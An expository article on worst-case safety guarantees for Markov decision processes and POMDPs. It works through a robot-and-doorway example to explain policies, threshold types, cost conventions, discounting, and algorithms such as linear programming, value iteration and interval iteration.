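# Worst-case safety guarantees for Markov decision processes and POMDPs

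## Markov decision processes, policies and a worked example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves step by step between states, with each move determined partly by chance and partly by choice. The choices may belong to a planner, an opponent or an environment that nobody controls. Engineers use MDPs to describe robots, network protocols, power management and randomised algorithms. The goal of a safety analysis is a worst-case guarantee, which is a proof that the probability of a bad outcome, or an expected cost, stays within a limit whatever choices are made. Simulation provides weaker evidence because it covers only the behaviour that occurred during the simulated runs.

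The model comes from operations research. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied a machine that sometimes produces a defective item and sometimes breaks down, and looked for the inspection and replacement rule that minimises expected production cost. Computer scientists took up the worst-case question in the 1980s, for concurrent programs whose processes make random choices while a scheduler outside the programmer's control decides which process runs next. *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, by Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, gave conditions under which such processes reach a goal with probability 1 under any fair schedule (roughly, one that never ignores a process forever). *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs*, by Hart and Sharir (1985), gave methods for computing the worst-case probability of termination. Programs called probabilistic model checkers now automate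 this kind of analysis. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, by Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), describes nineteen tools for MDPs and related models.

### States, actions and costs

*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) defines an MDP with a finite set of states, including a start state, and a finite set of actions. Each state s has a non-empty set A(s) of available actions, so the system cannot get stuck. Each available action a has a probability distribution over next states, where P(s, a, t) is the probability of moving from s to t under action a. For fixed s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. At each step, an action is chosen from A(s), and then the next state is drawn at random from that action's distribution. A cost function assigns a non-negative number c(s, a) to each action in each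 state, which may represent time, energy or money.

The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. This is the Markov property, and it means that the state must include any part of the past that affects the probabilities. In the machine that Bellman studied, the chance of a breakdown depends on how long each part has run, so a state lists, for each source of failure, the number of items produced since that source was last inspected.

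State spaces grow quickly for this reason. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, models a children's board game with a die, four fruit trees and a raven. Each state records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the current throw, and the full game has about 22,500 states.

### A robot, a corridor and a doorway

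A much smaller model has all the same parts. A robot in a corridor must pass a doorway to reach its goal. In the corridor, the robot can go fast, go slow or wait. At the doorway, the environment, meaning whoever else is in the building, chooses whether to block the way or leave it clear. The run ends when the robot crashes or reaches the goal.

| State | Who chooses | Action | What can happen | Cost |
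|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Robot | fast | crash 0.1, doorway 0.9 | 2 |
| Corridor | Robot | slow | crash 0.02, doorway 0.98 | 4 |
| Corridor | Robot | wait | corridor 1 | 1 |
| Doorway | Environment | clear | crash 0.02, goal 0.98 | 1 |
| Doorway | Environment | blocked | corridor 0.5, goal 0.5 | 3 |

At a blocked doorway, the robot loses time and returns to the corridor with probability 1/2, but it cannot crash. Going through a clear doorway is quick but carries a small risk of a crash. Every state needs an available action, so the crash and goal states each have a single action that keeps the robot there at cost 0.

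### Policies and the chains they induce

A path records one run as an alternating sequence of states and actions in which every transition has positive probability. One example is corridor, fast, doorway, blocked, corridor, fast, crash. That path has no probability yet, because the model does not include the probability that the robot goes fast or that the doorway is blocked. A policy, also called a scheduler, strategy or adversary, fills this gap. It is a function that takes the path so far and returns an action available in the last state or, more generally, a probability distribution over those actions. In the corridor example, a single policy chooses actions for both the robot and the doorway. It may depend on every state visited so far, whereas a policy in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) may depend only on observations.

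Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system in which every move has a known probability. In general, this induced chain has infinitely many states, one for every finite path of the MDP, because a policy may prescribe something different after each path.

Simple policies give small chains. A policy is memoryless if its action depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. Under a memoryless policy, the chain has the same states as the MDP. By contrast, a policy that blocks the doorway only on the robot's first arrival needs one bit of memory, so its chain has two copies of the corridor and of the doorway, one for before the first blockage and one for after.

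### Two crash probabilities by hand

Take first the policy under which the robot always goes fast and the doorway is always clear. The robot crashes in the corridor with probability 0.1. With probability 0.9 it gets to the doorway, where it crashes with probability 0.02. The total is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118.

Now let the robot always go fast and the environment always block. The robot may return to the corridor any number of times, so the calculation needs the general definition. The probability of a finite path in a Markov chain is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The path in the example above, with one blockage, one return and then a crash, has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The probability of reaching a set of states is the sum of the probabilities of all finite paths that enter the set for the first time at their last step. Here there is one such path for each number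 of returns, and every return multiplies the probability by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45:

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.45² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.45) = 2/11, about 0.182.

A single equation gives the same number. Let p be the probability of a crash from the corridor. A robot that comes back to the corridor is exactly where it started, so its chance of crashing from there is p again. Hence

p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × p,

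and so 0.55 p = 0.1.

Over the whole run, a blockage at the doorway is more dangerous than a clear passage, because half of the robots that meet a blockage have to go down the corridor again at a risk of 0.1. Looking at the doorway alone gives the opposite order, since a blockage there has no chance of causing a crash, compared with 0.02 for a clear passage.

### Expected cost until the run ends

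The same policies have an expected cost, the average over all runs of the sum of the costs paid until the crash or the goal. With a clear doorway the robot pays 2 in the corridor and, in nine runs out of ten, another 1 at the doorway, which makes 2.9. With a blocked doorway the cost e from the corridor satisfies

e = 2 + 0.9 × (3 + 0.5 × e),

which gives e = 94/11, about 8.55.

The robot stops accumulating cost when it crashes, just as it does when it reaches the goal. The expected cost is 2.9, below the 3 of a complete trip, only because one robot in ten crashes before it reaches the doorway. A low expected cost is therefore not evidence of safety in a model of this kind, unless the modeller also assigns a cost to the crash itself.

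Some runs never end. A robot that always waits stays in the corridor forever, without crashing or arriving. Forejt and colleagues assign infinite cost to every run that fails to reach the target, so any positive probability of never reaching it makes the expected cost infinite. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) call this convention standard in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, but they also treat an alternative that adds up the costs along the endless run. Both conventions give the waiting robot an infinite cost, since each wait costs 1. If waiting were free, the cost would still be infinite under the first convention but 0 under the second.

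### Known odds and open choices

Whether a fast robot crashes is a random step with known odds, here 0.1, perhaps estimated from trials of its brakes. Whether someone blocks the doorway is also uncertain, but it is an open choice that has no odds in the model. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) make this distinction for the states of a concurrent program. Given probabilities decide the next move in "randomizing" states, and a scheduler decides it in "nondeterministic" states, possibly using the whole history. They count a program as correct only if it meets its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler, a requirement they trace to Vardi (1985) and to Pnueli and Zuck (1986).

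Forejt and colleagues give several reasons to leave a choice open. The system may interact with components whose behaviour is unknown, or it may run several processes side by side whose steps interleave in an unknown order. The designer may also not have settled some part of the system yet, or may find it too complex to model in detail, and so allow everything that part could do. Lecture slides for the model checker PRISM add the case of a security protocol with an unknown adversary. Guessing how often the adversary takes each action would be imprecise, and an attacker who learned of the guess could act against it. The robot's three actions are also open choices, but they are options for a controller, and a designer can remove the dangerous ones.

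The doorway shows what a guess would do to the result. Suppose the designer assumes that the robot, always going fast, finds the doorway blocked with probability q at each arrival, independently of the past. The equation for the crash probability becomes

p = 0.1 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × 0.02 + q × 0.5 × p],

with the solution p = (0.118 − 0.018 q) / (1 − 0.45 q). If q is 0.1, the crash probability is about 0.122. If people in fact block the doorway two times in three, it is 0.151, and the assurance given on the basis of 0.122 was false. Independence is a further guess. A trolley left in the doorway will probably still be there when the robot comes back, and then even a correct average frequency gives the wrong number.

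Leaving the choice open gives a pessimistic bound. The figure of 0.182 assumes that every arrival meets an obstacle, which may not be true of any real building. Where good records of the doorway exist, a random step with measured probabilities gives a tighter and more useful result. Intermediate models assume only that the probabilities lie in some range. The open choice is for cases where a wrong frequency would do more harm than a pessimistic bound.

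### Why six policies are enough

A bound that holds for every policy must cover infinitely many policies, including those that randomise and those that react to the whole past. For the two quantities computed here, it is enough to consider memoryless deterministic policies. By a classical theorem, some such policy in a finite MDP attains the largest probability of reaching a given set of states, and some such policy attains the smallest. Forejt and colleagues state the same for the expected cost until a target is reached. A finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so the least upper bound over all policies is a maximum that one of them achieves, as *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes for reachability. The corridor has six such policies, since there are three actions for the robot and two for the doorway.

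The reason is the Markov property. Whenever the robot arrives at the doorway, it faces the same states and the same odds, with no limit on time, so a choice that does the most damage at the first arrival also does the most damage at the tenth. For a robot that always goes fast, only two memoryless deterministic policies remain, and their crash probabilities, 0.118 and 2/11, are the minimum and maximum over all patterns of blocking. For example, blocking once and then leaving the way clear gives 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.118 = 0.153, which lies between the two.

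The argument fails once time is limited. Suppose we want the probability that the fast robot crashes within its first four steps. Always leaving the doorway clear still gives 0.118. Always blocking it now gives only 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.145, since the robot has no time for a third trip down the corridor. Blocking it once and then leaving it clear still gives 0.153, which is now the highest of the three. At the second arrival only one step remains, so returning to the corridor can no longer lead to a crash, but a clear doorway still can. The choice that maximizes the crash probability therefore depends on the number of steps left, which a memoryless policy cannot take into account. Forejt and colleagues give a three-state example of the same effect, in which a policy that takes a loop exactly twice before leaving it earns the largest reward at the third step.

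A policy may also need memory to meet requirements about order, for instance that a robot visit a storeroom and then a charging point. Such requirements can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens along a run. For general temporal logic requirements, optimal policies are still deterministic and need only finite memory (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*).

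## The safety question: which choices, which threshold, which direction

A crash probability becomes a safety question once someone sets a limit on it. Given an MDP, a set Bad of states and a threshold λ between 0 and 1, the problem is to decide whether

Pr^σ(reach Bad) ≤ λ for every policy σ.

Pr^σ(reach Bad) is the probability of ever entering Bad under σ, with no limit on the number of steps. The condition holds exactly when the largest of these probabilities over all σ, the worst-case value, is at most λ. If Bad contains only the crash state, the worst-case value in the corridor is 2/11, about 0.182, so the condition holds for λ = 0.2 but not for λ = 0.15.

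A single policy is enough to show that a threshold fails. If the robot always goes fast and someone always blocks the doorway, the robot crashes with probability 0.182, which anyone can confirm by solving one equation. The violating policy doesn't have to be the worst one, since blocking the doorway once and then leaving it clear gives 0.153, which also exceeds the threshold of 0.15. A violating policy describes an attack if an outsider makes the harmful choices, or a bad plan if a planner makes them. The robot's designer could respond by removing the fast action.

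Showing that a threshold holds requires an argument that covers all policies. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with nine states in which policies see only observations. The best memoryless policy reaches a target state with probability of about 0.58. A policy that acts differently in its first step reaches it with probability of about 0.64, which refutes an upper threshold of 0.6. No policy achieves a probability of 0.7, but testing policies one at a time could not prove that. An attempted proof can also fail merely because its bound is too loose, in which case it yields no violating policy.

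### Four kinds of threshold

A requirement can set a maximum or a minimum on either a probability or a cost, which gives four forms. In the table, the example about errors comes from the PRISM manual, and the two about a robot and its surroundings come from Kwiatkowska and colleagues. The last column gives the worst-case value in the corridor, where "success" means reaching the goal and cost accumulates until the crash or the goal.

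| Requirement | Condition | Example | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm | largest probability of harm ≤ λ | The probability of more than 5 errors in the first 100 time units is below 0.1 | 2/11 |
| Minimum chance of success | smallest probability of success ≥ λ | The robot reaches its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8 | 0 |
| Budget | largest expected cost ≤ κ | The robot enters the hazard at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps | infinite |
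| Floor | smallest expected cost ≥ κ | Any attacker must spend at least 100 hours on average to break in | 2.9 |

In the floor form, no policy's expected cost falls below the threshold. A floor is useful when a high cost is desirable, as when the cost measures an attacker's effort. In the corridor the floor is 2.9, the robot's expected cost if it always goes fast and the doorway is always clear. Going slow through a clear doorway has a cost of 4.98, blockages have a higher cost still, and every wait adds 1, so no combination of choices ends the run with an expected cost below 2.9.

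A minimum-reward guarantee takes the same form, with rewards in place of costs, and requires the system to earn at least κ on average whatever happens. In *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022) obtain the smallest expected reward by negating all rewards and applying a method for finding the largest. Requiring an expected reward of at least 10 is therefore the same as requiring its negative to be at most −10.

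A limit on the average cost does not limit the cost of each run. The average here is at least 2.9, but runs in which a fast robot crashes in the corridor cost only 2. Runs can also cost far more than the average. If a fast robot always meets a blockage, its average cost is about 8.55, but with probability 0.45³, about 0.09, it returns to the corridor at least three times and the run costs 17 or more. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its own safety constraint limits only the expected sum of costs, so single runs can exceed the limit. An alternative that does address single runs is to bound the probability that the cost exceeds a given amount. This is again a limit on the probability of reaching Bad, in a larger model whose states also record the cost so far.

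### Who makes the choices

Kwiatkowska and colleagues define verification as checking that every policy satisfies a requirement, and synthesis as finding one policy that does. If the requirement limits the probability of harm to λ, verification compares λ with the largest probability of harm under any policy, and synthesis compares it with the smallest. A small minimum proves only that some policy is safe, so it isn't enough for verification.

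The designer of a robot for a building usually controls only the robot, and so needs one policy for it that works whatever happens at the doorway. Neither verification nor synthesis quite fits this problem, because verification treats all choices as adversarial, including the robot's, and synthesis treats them all as cooperative, including those at the doorway. A turn-based stochastic game separates the two kinds of choice by assigning each state to one player.

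The next table compares the three arrangements in the corridor. It leaves out the wait action, whose effect needs separate treatment.

| Assumption | Policies considered | Crash probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choices are adversarial | every robot policy, every doorway policy | 0.182 | 13.6 |
| The designer chooses, the environment is adversarial | the best robot policy, every doorway policy | 0.0396 | 8.55 |
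| All choices cooperate | the best robot policy, the best doorway policy | 0.0392 | 2.9 |

A proof that covers all choices gives the strongest assurance, because it holds even for a planner that nobody has tested. But it is pessimistic, and here it gives a crash probability more than four times as high as a careful robot can guarantee. The guarantee of 0.0396 holds only if the robot follows the chosen policy, which is to go slow. Once that policy is fixed, only the environment's choices remain, so checking it is again a verification problem. The cooperative figures show what is possible if everyone helps, but they offer no guarantee if anyone does not.

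The crash and cost figures for the designer's choice come from different policies. Going slow limits the crash probability to 0.0396 but can have an expected cost of 13.6, while going fast limits the expected cost to 8.55 but has a crash probability of up to 0.182. A designer who wants to limit both has to require a single policy to meet both limits.

Larger systems have more than two parties. *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues, 2013) defines a logic in which a requirement names a coalition of players and treats everyone else as an opponent. For example, a requirement can state that nodes 1 and 2 of a network can make a protocol terminate within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever nodes 3 and 4 do. Every choice is adversarial if the coalition is empty and cooperative if it includes all players. What can be guaranteed can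 depend on who is in the coalition. In a small three-player example, players 1 and 3 together can guarantee a probability of 0.5 of reaching a target state, but players 1 and 2 cannot guarantee any positive probability, since player 3 can keep the run away from the target forever.

In turn-based stochastic games whose players see every state, the value is the same whether the controller or the environment commits to a policy first. This property is called determinacy. It means that requiring "some controller works against every environment" gives the same value as requiring "for every environment, some controller works", even though the second lets the designer learn the environment's policy before choosing. It follows that if no controller can guarantee a success probability of at least q, the environment has one policy that keeps the probability below q against every controller. Chen and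 colleagues state this as an equivalence in their logic. A failed search for a controller therefore corresponds to an attack, just as a failed threshold does in verification.

### Doing nothing as a safe policy

With the wait action restored, the robot can solve the avoidance problem by never moving, because the formal requirement does not include the task. It then crashes with probability 0 whatever happens at the doorway, so it meets every limit on harm.

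The usual remedy is a reach-avoid requirement, which combines safety with progress. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reaching a state in a set Good without visiting Bad first. Under this requirement, a robot that always waits succeeds with probability 0, while one that goes slow succeeds with probability at least 0.9604 against every doorway policy, and no robot policy can guarantee more.

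A reach-avoid requirement still permits long delays because it has no deadline. A robot that waits a thousand times and then goes slow succeeds with the same probability of 0.9604. The designer can force earlier movement by limiting the number of steps, or by setting a budget that each wait partly uses up.

In some tasks, the user wants the agent to avoid danger forever and doesn't need it to reach a final destination. In an example by Chakraborty and colleagues, a robot on a grid sees only the colour of its current cell and must never enter a dangerous one. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. Their policy moves right three times, which brings the robot to the safe column with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and then moves up and down between two cells forever.

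In verification, the wait action causes the opposite problem. It cannot raise the largest crash probability, but it reduces the smallest probability of success to 0 and makes the largest expected cost infinite, as the table of thresholds shows. These values are correct for a planner that is allowed to wait forever. If the designer removes the action, every run ends with probability 1, and the smallest probability of success becomes 1 − 2/11, about 0.818. Limiting harm and guaranteeing success are then the same problem. Allowing a fixed number of waits, tracked by a counter in the state, has the same effect on the probability of success and still lets the robot pause.

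### Costs of runs that never end

If waiting has zero cost, the two conventions for endless runs also give different thresholds in the corridor. If endless runs have infinite cost, the smallest expected cost until the crash or the goal remains 2.9 and the largest is infinite. If endless runs have the cost they accumulate, the smallest falls to 0, because the robot can wait forever, and the largest is 13.6.

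The equation for the minimum leaves the choice open. Let e be the smallest expected cost from the corridor. Going fast and meeting a clear doorway gives 2.9, and a free wait leads back to the same state at cost e, so

e = min(2.9, e).

Every number from 0 to 2.9 is a solution. The smallest is the value under the accumulating convention, and the largest is the value under the infinite convention. A program that starts from 0 and repeatedly applies the equation stays at 0, which is wrong under the infinite convention. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) handles loops of this kind by first replacing zero rewards with a positive number to get an upper bound, and then computing the largest solution from above.

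Chen and colleagues match each convention to a purpose. Infinite cost suits the expected time to complete an algorithm, because an algorithm that never finishes should not look fast. Accumulated cost suits the use of a resource such as energy, which the system consumes whether or not it finishes. A third convention, which counts runs that miss the target as 0, suits a designer who rewards good behaviour and does not want to favour runs that never terminate. Applied to a cost that the robot tries to minimise, this convention would give waiting forever a total cost of 0, even if each wait costs 1. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) studies another option, which is to average only over the runs that reach the goal. For a fast robot and a clear doorway, this gives 3 instead of 2.9 because it leaves out the crashes.

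PRISM uses the infinite convention for costs up to a target. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the largest expected cost is finite exactly when every policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the smallest is finite exactly when some policy does. The choice of target therefore matters as much as the convention. If the target is the goal alone, even the smallest expected cost in the corridor is infinite, because every policy that moves carries some risk of a crash. PRISM also has a total-reward query, which adds up the costs along the whole run without a target, according to its *Reward-based properties*. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) avoids the ambiguity by treating the expected cost as well defined only if all policies reach the target with probability 1.

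When the guarantee is a lower bound on cost, its meaning depends on how endless runs are counted. If waiting is free and endless runs are assigned infinite cost, 2.9 is the minimum cost of finishing. The bound does not apply to a robot that waits forever, which accumulates no cost. A lower bound on the cost of finishing is the natural choice for measuring an attacker's effort, because an attacker who never finishes does no harm.

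### Why discounting is unsuitable

Much of the planning literature handles endless runs by discounting, which multiplies the cost at step i by γ^i, for some discount factor γ below 1, so that sums of bounded costs stay finite. For safety, this has the unacceptable side effect of making later harm count for less. With γ = 0.95, the weight of step 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. A policy that is certain to cause harm at step 100, and not before, would therefore meet a limit of 0.01 on discounted harm.

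Discounting can also reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose someone always blocks the doorway. One robot goes slow at once, and another waits 60 times and then always goes fast. Their real crash probabilities are 0.039 and 0.182. If a crash at step i counts as 0.95^i, their discounted values are about 0.034 and 0.007, so the second robot appears safer only because its crashes happen later.

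*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) proves that the discounted value is strictly below the maximum probability of reaching a target whenever reaching it takes more than one step. If the best policy needs n steps to reach the target with probability p, the discounted value can be as low as γ^n p. This underestimate is merely cautious when the requirement sets a minimum probability of success. When the requirement limits the probability of harm, however, it understates the danger, and an upper bound on the discounted value may not be an upper bound on the real probability.

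*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the discounted crash probability a consistent interpretation by treating γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. With γ = 0.95, a run lasts about 20 steps on average. The discounted crash probability is correct for a robot that shuts down at random in this way, but most robots do not.

Discounting remains common because it makes learning easier. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from trial runs without knowing the transition probabilities. For discounted rewards, some learning algorithms have a proven limit on how often they act badly before they succeed. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no learning algorithm can have such a guarantee for safety requirements in general. It also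 proves that no translation of safety into discounted rewards that a learner could carry out without knowing the probabilities ensures that nearly optimal policies for the rewards are nearly optimal for safety.

Over a fixed number of steps, the error can be controlled. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a limit δ on the probability of any unsafe state up to step T with a discounted constraint on costs. The resulting violation is at most on the order of δT(1 − γ), which vanishes as γ approaches 1. A stricter constraint removes the violation entirely, but for T = 100 and γ = 0.95, its formula makes the risk allowed at each step about 33 times smaller.

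### "Never" and "rarely"

Discounting does not affect whether a probability exceeds a limit of 0, because multiplying a positive probability by positive weights leaves it positive. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result of this kind, that a policy's discounted value for safe arrival is positive exactly when its undiscounted value is positive.

Whether a model meets a limit of 0 on harm depends only on which transitions are possible. Every policy reaches Bad with probability 0 exactly when no path leads there, which a search of the model's graph can check. Errors in the probabilities do not change the answer as long as the modeller has not left out a possible transition. With a positive threshold, the size of the probabilities matters. If the fast robot's risk in the corridor were 0.12 instead of 0.1, the worst-case crash probability would be 0.214, which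 exceeds the threshold of 0.2.

Researchers disagree about which requirement suits serious harm. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable" and requires that the system never visit unsafe states. It does this by limiting the expected discounted cost to 0, which suffices because costs cannot be negative. *ProSh* (2025) illustrates how a total ban can reduce reward, using a small model with a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The best permitted policy takes a risky but rewarding action half of the time and earns an average reward of 0.5, whereas a filter that forbids all unsafe actions would block the risky one completely. But the policy meets the limit only on average, and some runs cost more than 0.5.

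In the corridor, the robot can only wait if the limit on the crash probability is 0. A limit of 0.04 also allows it to go slow, and a limit of 0.2 allows it to take any action.

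## Computing the worst case in a finite model

Listing every policy works for the corridor, which has only six. A model with 100 states and two actions in each has 2^100 memoryless deterministic policies, about 10^30. Practical methods instead compute the largest probability of reaching Bad from each state.

### The Bellman equations

Let x(s) be the largest probability of reaching Bad from state s. It is 1 if s is in Bad. In any other state, a policy picks an action, chance picks the next state t, and the worst that can follow is x(t), however the run got there. Hence

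x(s) = max over a in A(s) of Σ_t P(s, a, t) × x(t).

These are the Bellman equations. The Bellman operator is the rule that takes any list of values and computes the right-hand side for every state. The goal has value 0, since no path leads from it to the crash. With c for the corridor and d for the doorway, two equations remain:

c = max(0.1 + 0.9 d, 0.02 + 0.98 d, c)

d = max(0.02, 0.5 c)

The three terms for c correspond to going fast, going slow and waiting, and the two for d correspond to a clear and a blocked doorway. If going fast and a blocked doorway are the worst cases, c is 2/11, as found earlier, and d is half of that, 1/11. With these values, going slow gives only 0.109 and a clear doorway only 0.02, which confirms the assumption.

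The equations have other solutions, as the cost equation did when waiting was free. Every c from 2/11 to 1 is a solution, with d = c/2. For example, with c = 1 and d = 0.5, going fast gives 0.55, going slow gives 0.51 and waiting gives 1, so the maximum is 1, which equals c.

The true value is always the least non-negative solution. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) derives this from Kleene's fixed point theorem. If we start with the value 1 in Bad and 0 everywhere else, applying the Bellman operator k times gives the largest probability of reaching Bad within k steps. These probabilities rise towards the true value as k grows. Let y be any non-negative solution. The starting values are at most y in every state. Larger inputs to the operator never give smaller outputs, and the operator leaves y unchanged, so the values remain at most y after every application. Their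 limit, the true value, is therefore also at most y.

By the same argument, a list y that does not solve the equations is still an upper bound on the true values if y is at least 1 in Bad and applying the operator once raises none of its values.

### A linear program

Each maximum can be replaced by one inequality per action, which turns the problem into a linear program:

minimise c + d, subject to

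c ≥ 0.1 + 0.9 d

c ≥ 0.02 + 0.98 d

d ≥ 0.02

d ≥ 0.5 c

with c and d between 0 and 1. Waiting would add only c ≥ c. Any pair that satisfies the inequalities is an upper bound, by the argument above, and the true values satisfy them too, so the minimum is at 2/11 and 1/11. A threshold can need less than the minimum. The pair c = 0.2, d = 0.1 satisfies every inequality, which already proves that the crash probability is at most 0.2.

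The program has one variable per state and one inequality per action. The model with 10^30 policies needs just 100 variables and 200 inequalities, plus the limits of 0 and 1 on each variable. Known methods solve linear programs in time polynomial in the length of their description, which includes the digits of the probabilities. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues know of no other polynomial-time approach (*The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, 2026). Deadlines make the problem harder. According to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), computing an optimal policy for a given number of steps is EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

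The same computation can be used to check joint limits on several kinds of harm. Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, consider a robot whose mission can end in a collision, a fall or a loss of communication. For any chosen weights, solving the Bellman equations with each failure state's value set to its weight instead of 1 gives the largest possible weighted sum of the three probabilities. This maximum rules out any combination of probabilities with a larger weighted sum. The proof is complete once every combination not ruled out by any choice of weights tried so far lies within the limits.

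### Policy iteration

Policy iteration improves a policy in rounds. Each round solves the Markov chain that the current policy induces, then uses the computed values to find states with a better action and switches to it.

In the corridor example, the first policy has a slow robot and a clear doorway. Its crash probabilities are 0.0396 from the corridor and 0.02 from the doorway. Going fast raises the corridor probability to 0.118, so the robot switches to fast. Blocking the doorway yields 0.0198, which is less than 0.02, so the doorway stays clear. In the next round, blocking yields 0.5 × 0.118 = 0.059, so the doorway switches to blocked. No switch raises the crash probabilities of this third policy, fast and blocked, which are 2/11 from the corridor and 1/11 from the doorway.

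Policy iteration always terminates, since every round improves the policy and there are finitely many policies, but some models need exponentially many rounds. It also depends on solving the Markov chains accurately. For any ε > 0, Hartmanns and colleagues construct a model in which errors of at most ε make policy iteration miss an improvement and stop at a policy with value 0.1, although another policy achieves 0.5.

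### Value iteration and when to stop

Value iteration applies the Bellman operator repeatedly, starting from 1 in Bad and 0 elsewhere. The first round gives c = 0.1 and d = 0.02, and the second gives c = 0.118 and d = 0.05. The corridor's value c then goes to 0.145, 0.1531, 0.1653 and 0.1689, and after 30 rounds it is within 10^-6 of 2/11. The fourth value, 0.1531, is the worst case for a run of four steps, as in the earlier example.

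A common variant overwrites each value as soon as it computes a new one, so later calculations in the same round use the new value. If the corridor comes before the doorway, its values are then 0.1, 0.145 and 0.1653, and each round makes as much progress as two rounds without overwriting. The speed therefore depends on the order of the states. In tests by Hartmanns and colleagues, a random order made value iteration two to eight times slower than the usual order.

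Every number in the sequence is a lower bound on the worst-case crash probability. The fourth round is therefore enough to refute a limit of 0.15, but no round is enough to prove a limit of 0.2. Proving a minimum chance of success, however, requires a lower bound on the smallest probability of success, which value iteration from 0 provides even if it stops early.

For years, the usual rule was to stop value iteration when no value changed by more than a tolerance, often 10^-6, and report the latest values. This rule doesn't guarantee that those values are close to the true ones. For example, a state might lead to Bad with probability 10^-7, to safety with probability 10^-7, and otherwise back to itself. The two exits are equally likely, so the true value is 1/2. The first round changes the value from 0 to 10^-7, which is less than the tolerance, so the program stops and reports a risk of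 10^-7. If the program measures each change relative to the current value, it runs for about 912,000 rounds but still stops at 1/12. With a smaller tolerance, the same error can still occur if the exit probabilities are smaller too.

Established tools have returned wrong values because of this stopping rule. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small model with a true value of 0.75. With a tolerance of 10^-6, both returned 0.7248. A tolerance of 10^-8 gave 0.7497, where the error is still far larger than the tolerance. The rule stayed in use because value iteration converges quickly on most models that people had tried.

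### Interval iteration

Interval iteration, introduced by Haddad and Monmege, adds a second sequence that starts at 1 in every state that can reach Bad and at 0 everywhere else. Because the operator preserves order, this upper sequence never falls below the true values. The program stops when the two sequences are less than 2ε apart and returns the midpoint, whose error is less than ε.

The table shows both sequences for the corridor.

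| Round | From below | From above, without waiting | From above, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1531 | 0.3475 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.1689 | 0.2564 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.1760 | 0.2154 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1792 | 0.1969 | 1 |

In the case without waiting, the upper bound falls to 0.1969 by the tenth round, which proves that the true value is below the threshold of 0.2. The midpoint of the interval was already below 0.2 in the eighth round, but that doesn't prove that the true value is. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) therefore accepts a state only if every number in its interval satisfies the threshold.

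*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the number of rounds, which depends on the smallest transition probability and on how many steps a run may need before it can end. For the corridor without waiting, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 10^-6 after 684 rounds, though 36 are enough. Some models still need many rounds. The state with two exits of probability 10^-7 needs about 69 million, and PRISM and Storm needed roughly 300,000 on Quatmann and Katoen's example.

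### Waiting and end components

The last column of the table stays at 1 in every round because waiting in the corridor has the corridor's previous upper value, 1, and the update takes the maximum over actions. This bound is valid but useless. The lower sequence increases to the least solution of the Bellman equations, while the upper sequence stays at the greatest.

The corridor and its wait action form an end component. *Of Cores* (2019) defines an end component as a set of states and a selection of their actions that cannot leave the set and that connect every state in it to every other. A policy that starts in the set and uses only these actions stays there forever. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it.

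The solution is to collapse each maximal end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. In the corridor, this deletes the wait action. A policy inside a component can reach any of its states with probability 1 and take any exit from there, so all its states have the same value, and collapsing them does not change the maximum probability of reaching Bad. A component that has no exit and does not contain Bad gets the value 0. After the collapse, every policy eventually reaches Bad or a state with value 0, so the Bellman equations have only one solution and the two sequences converge to it.

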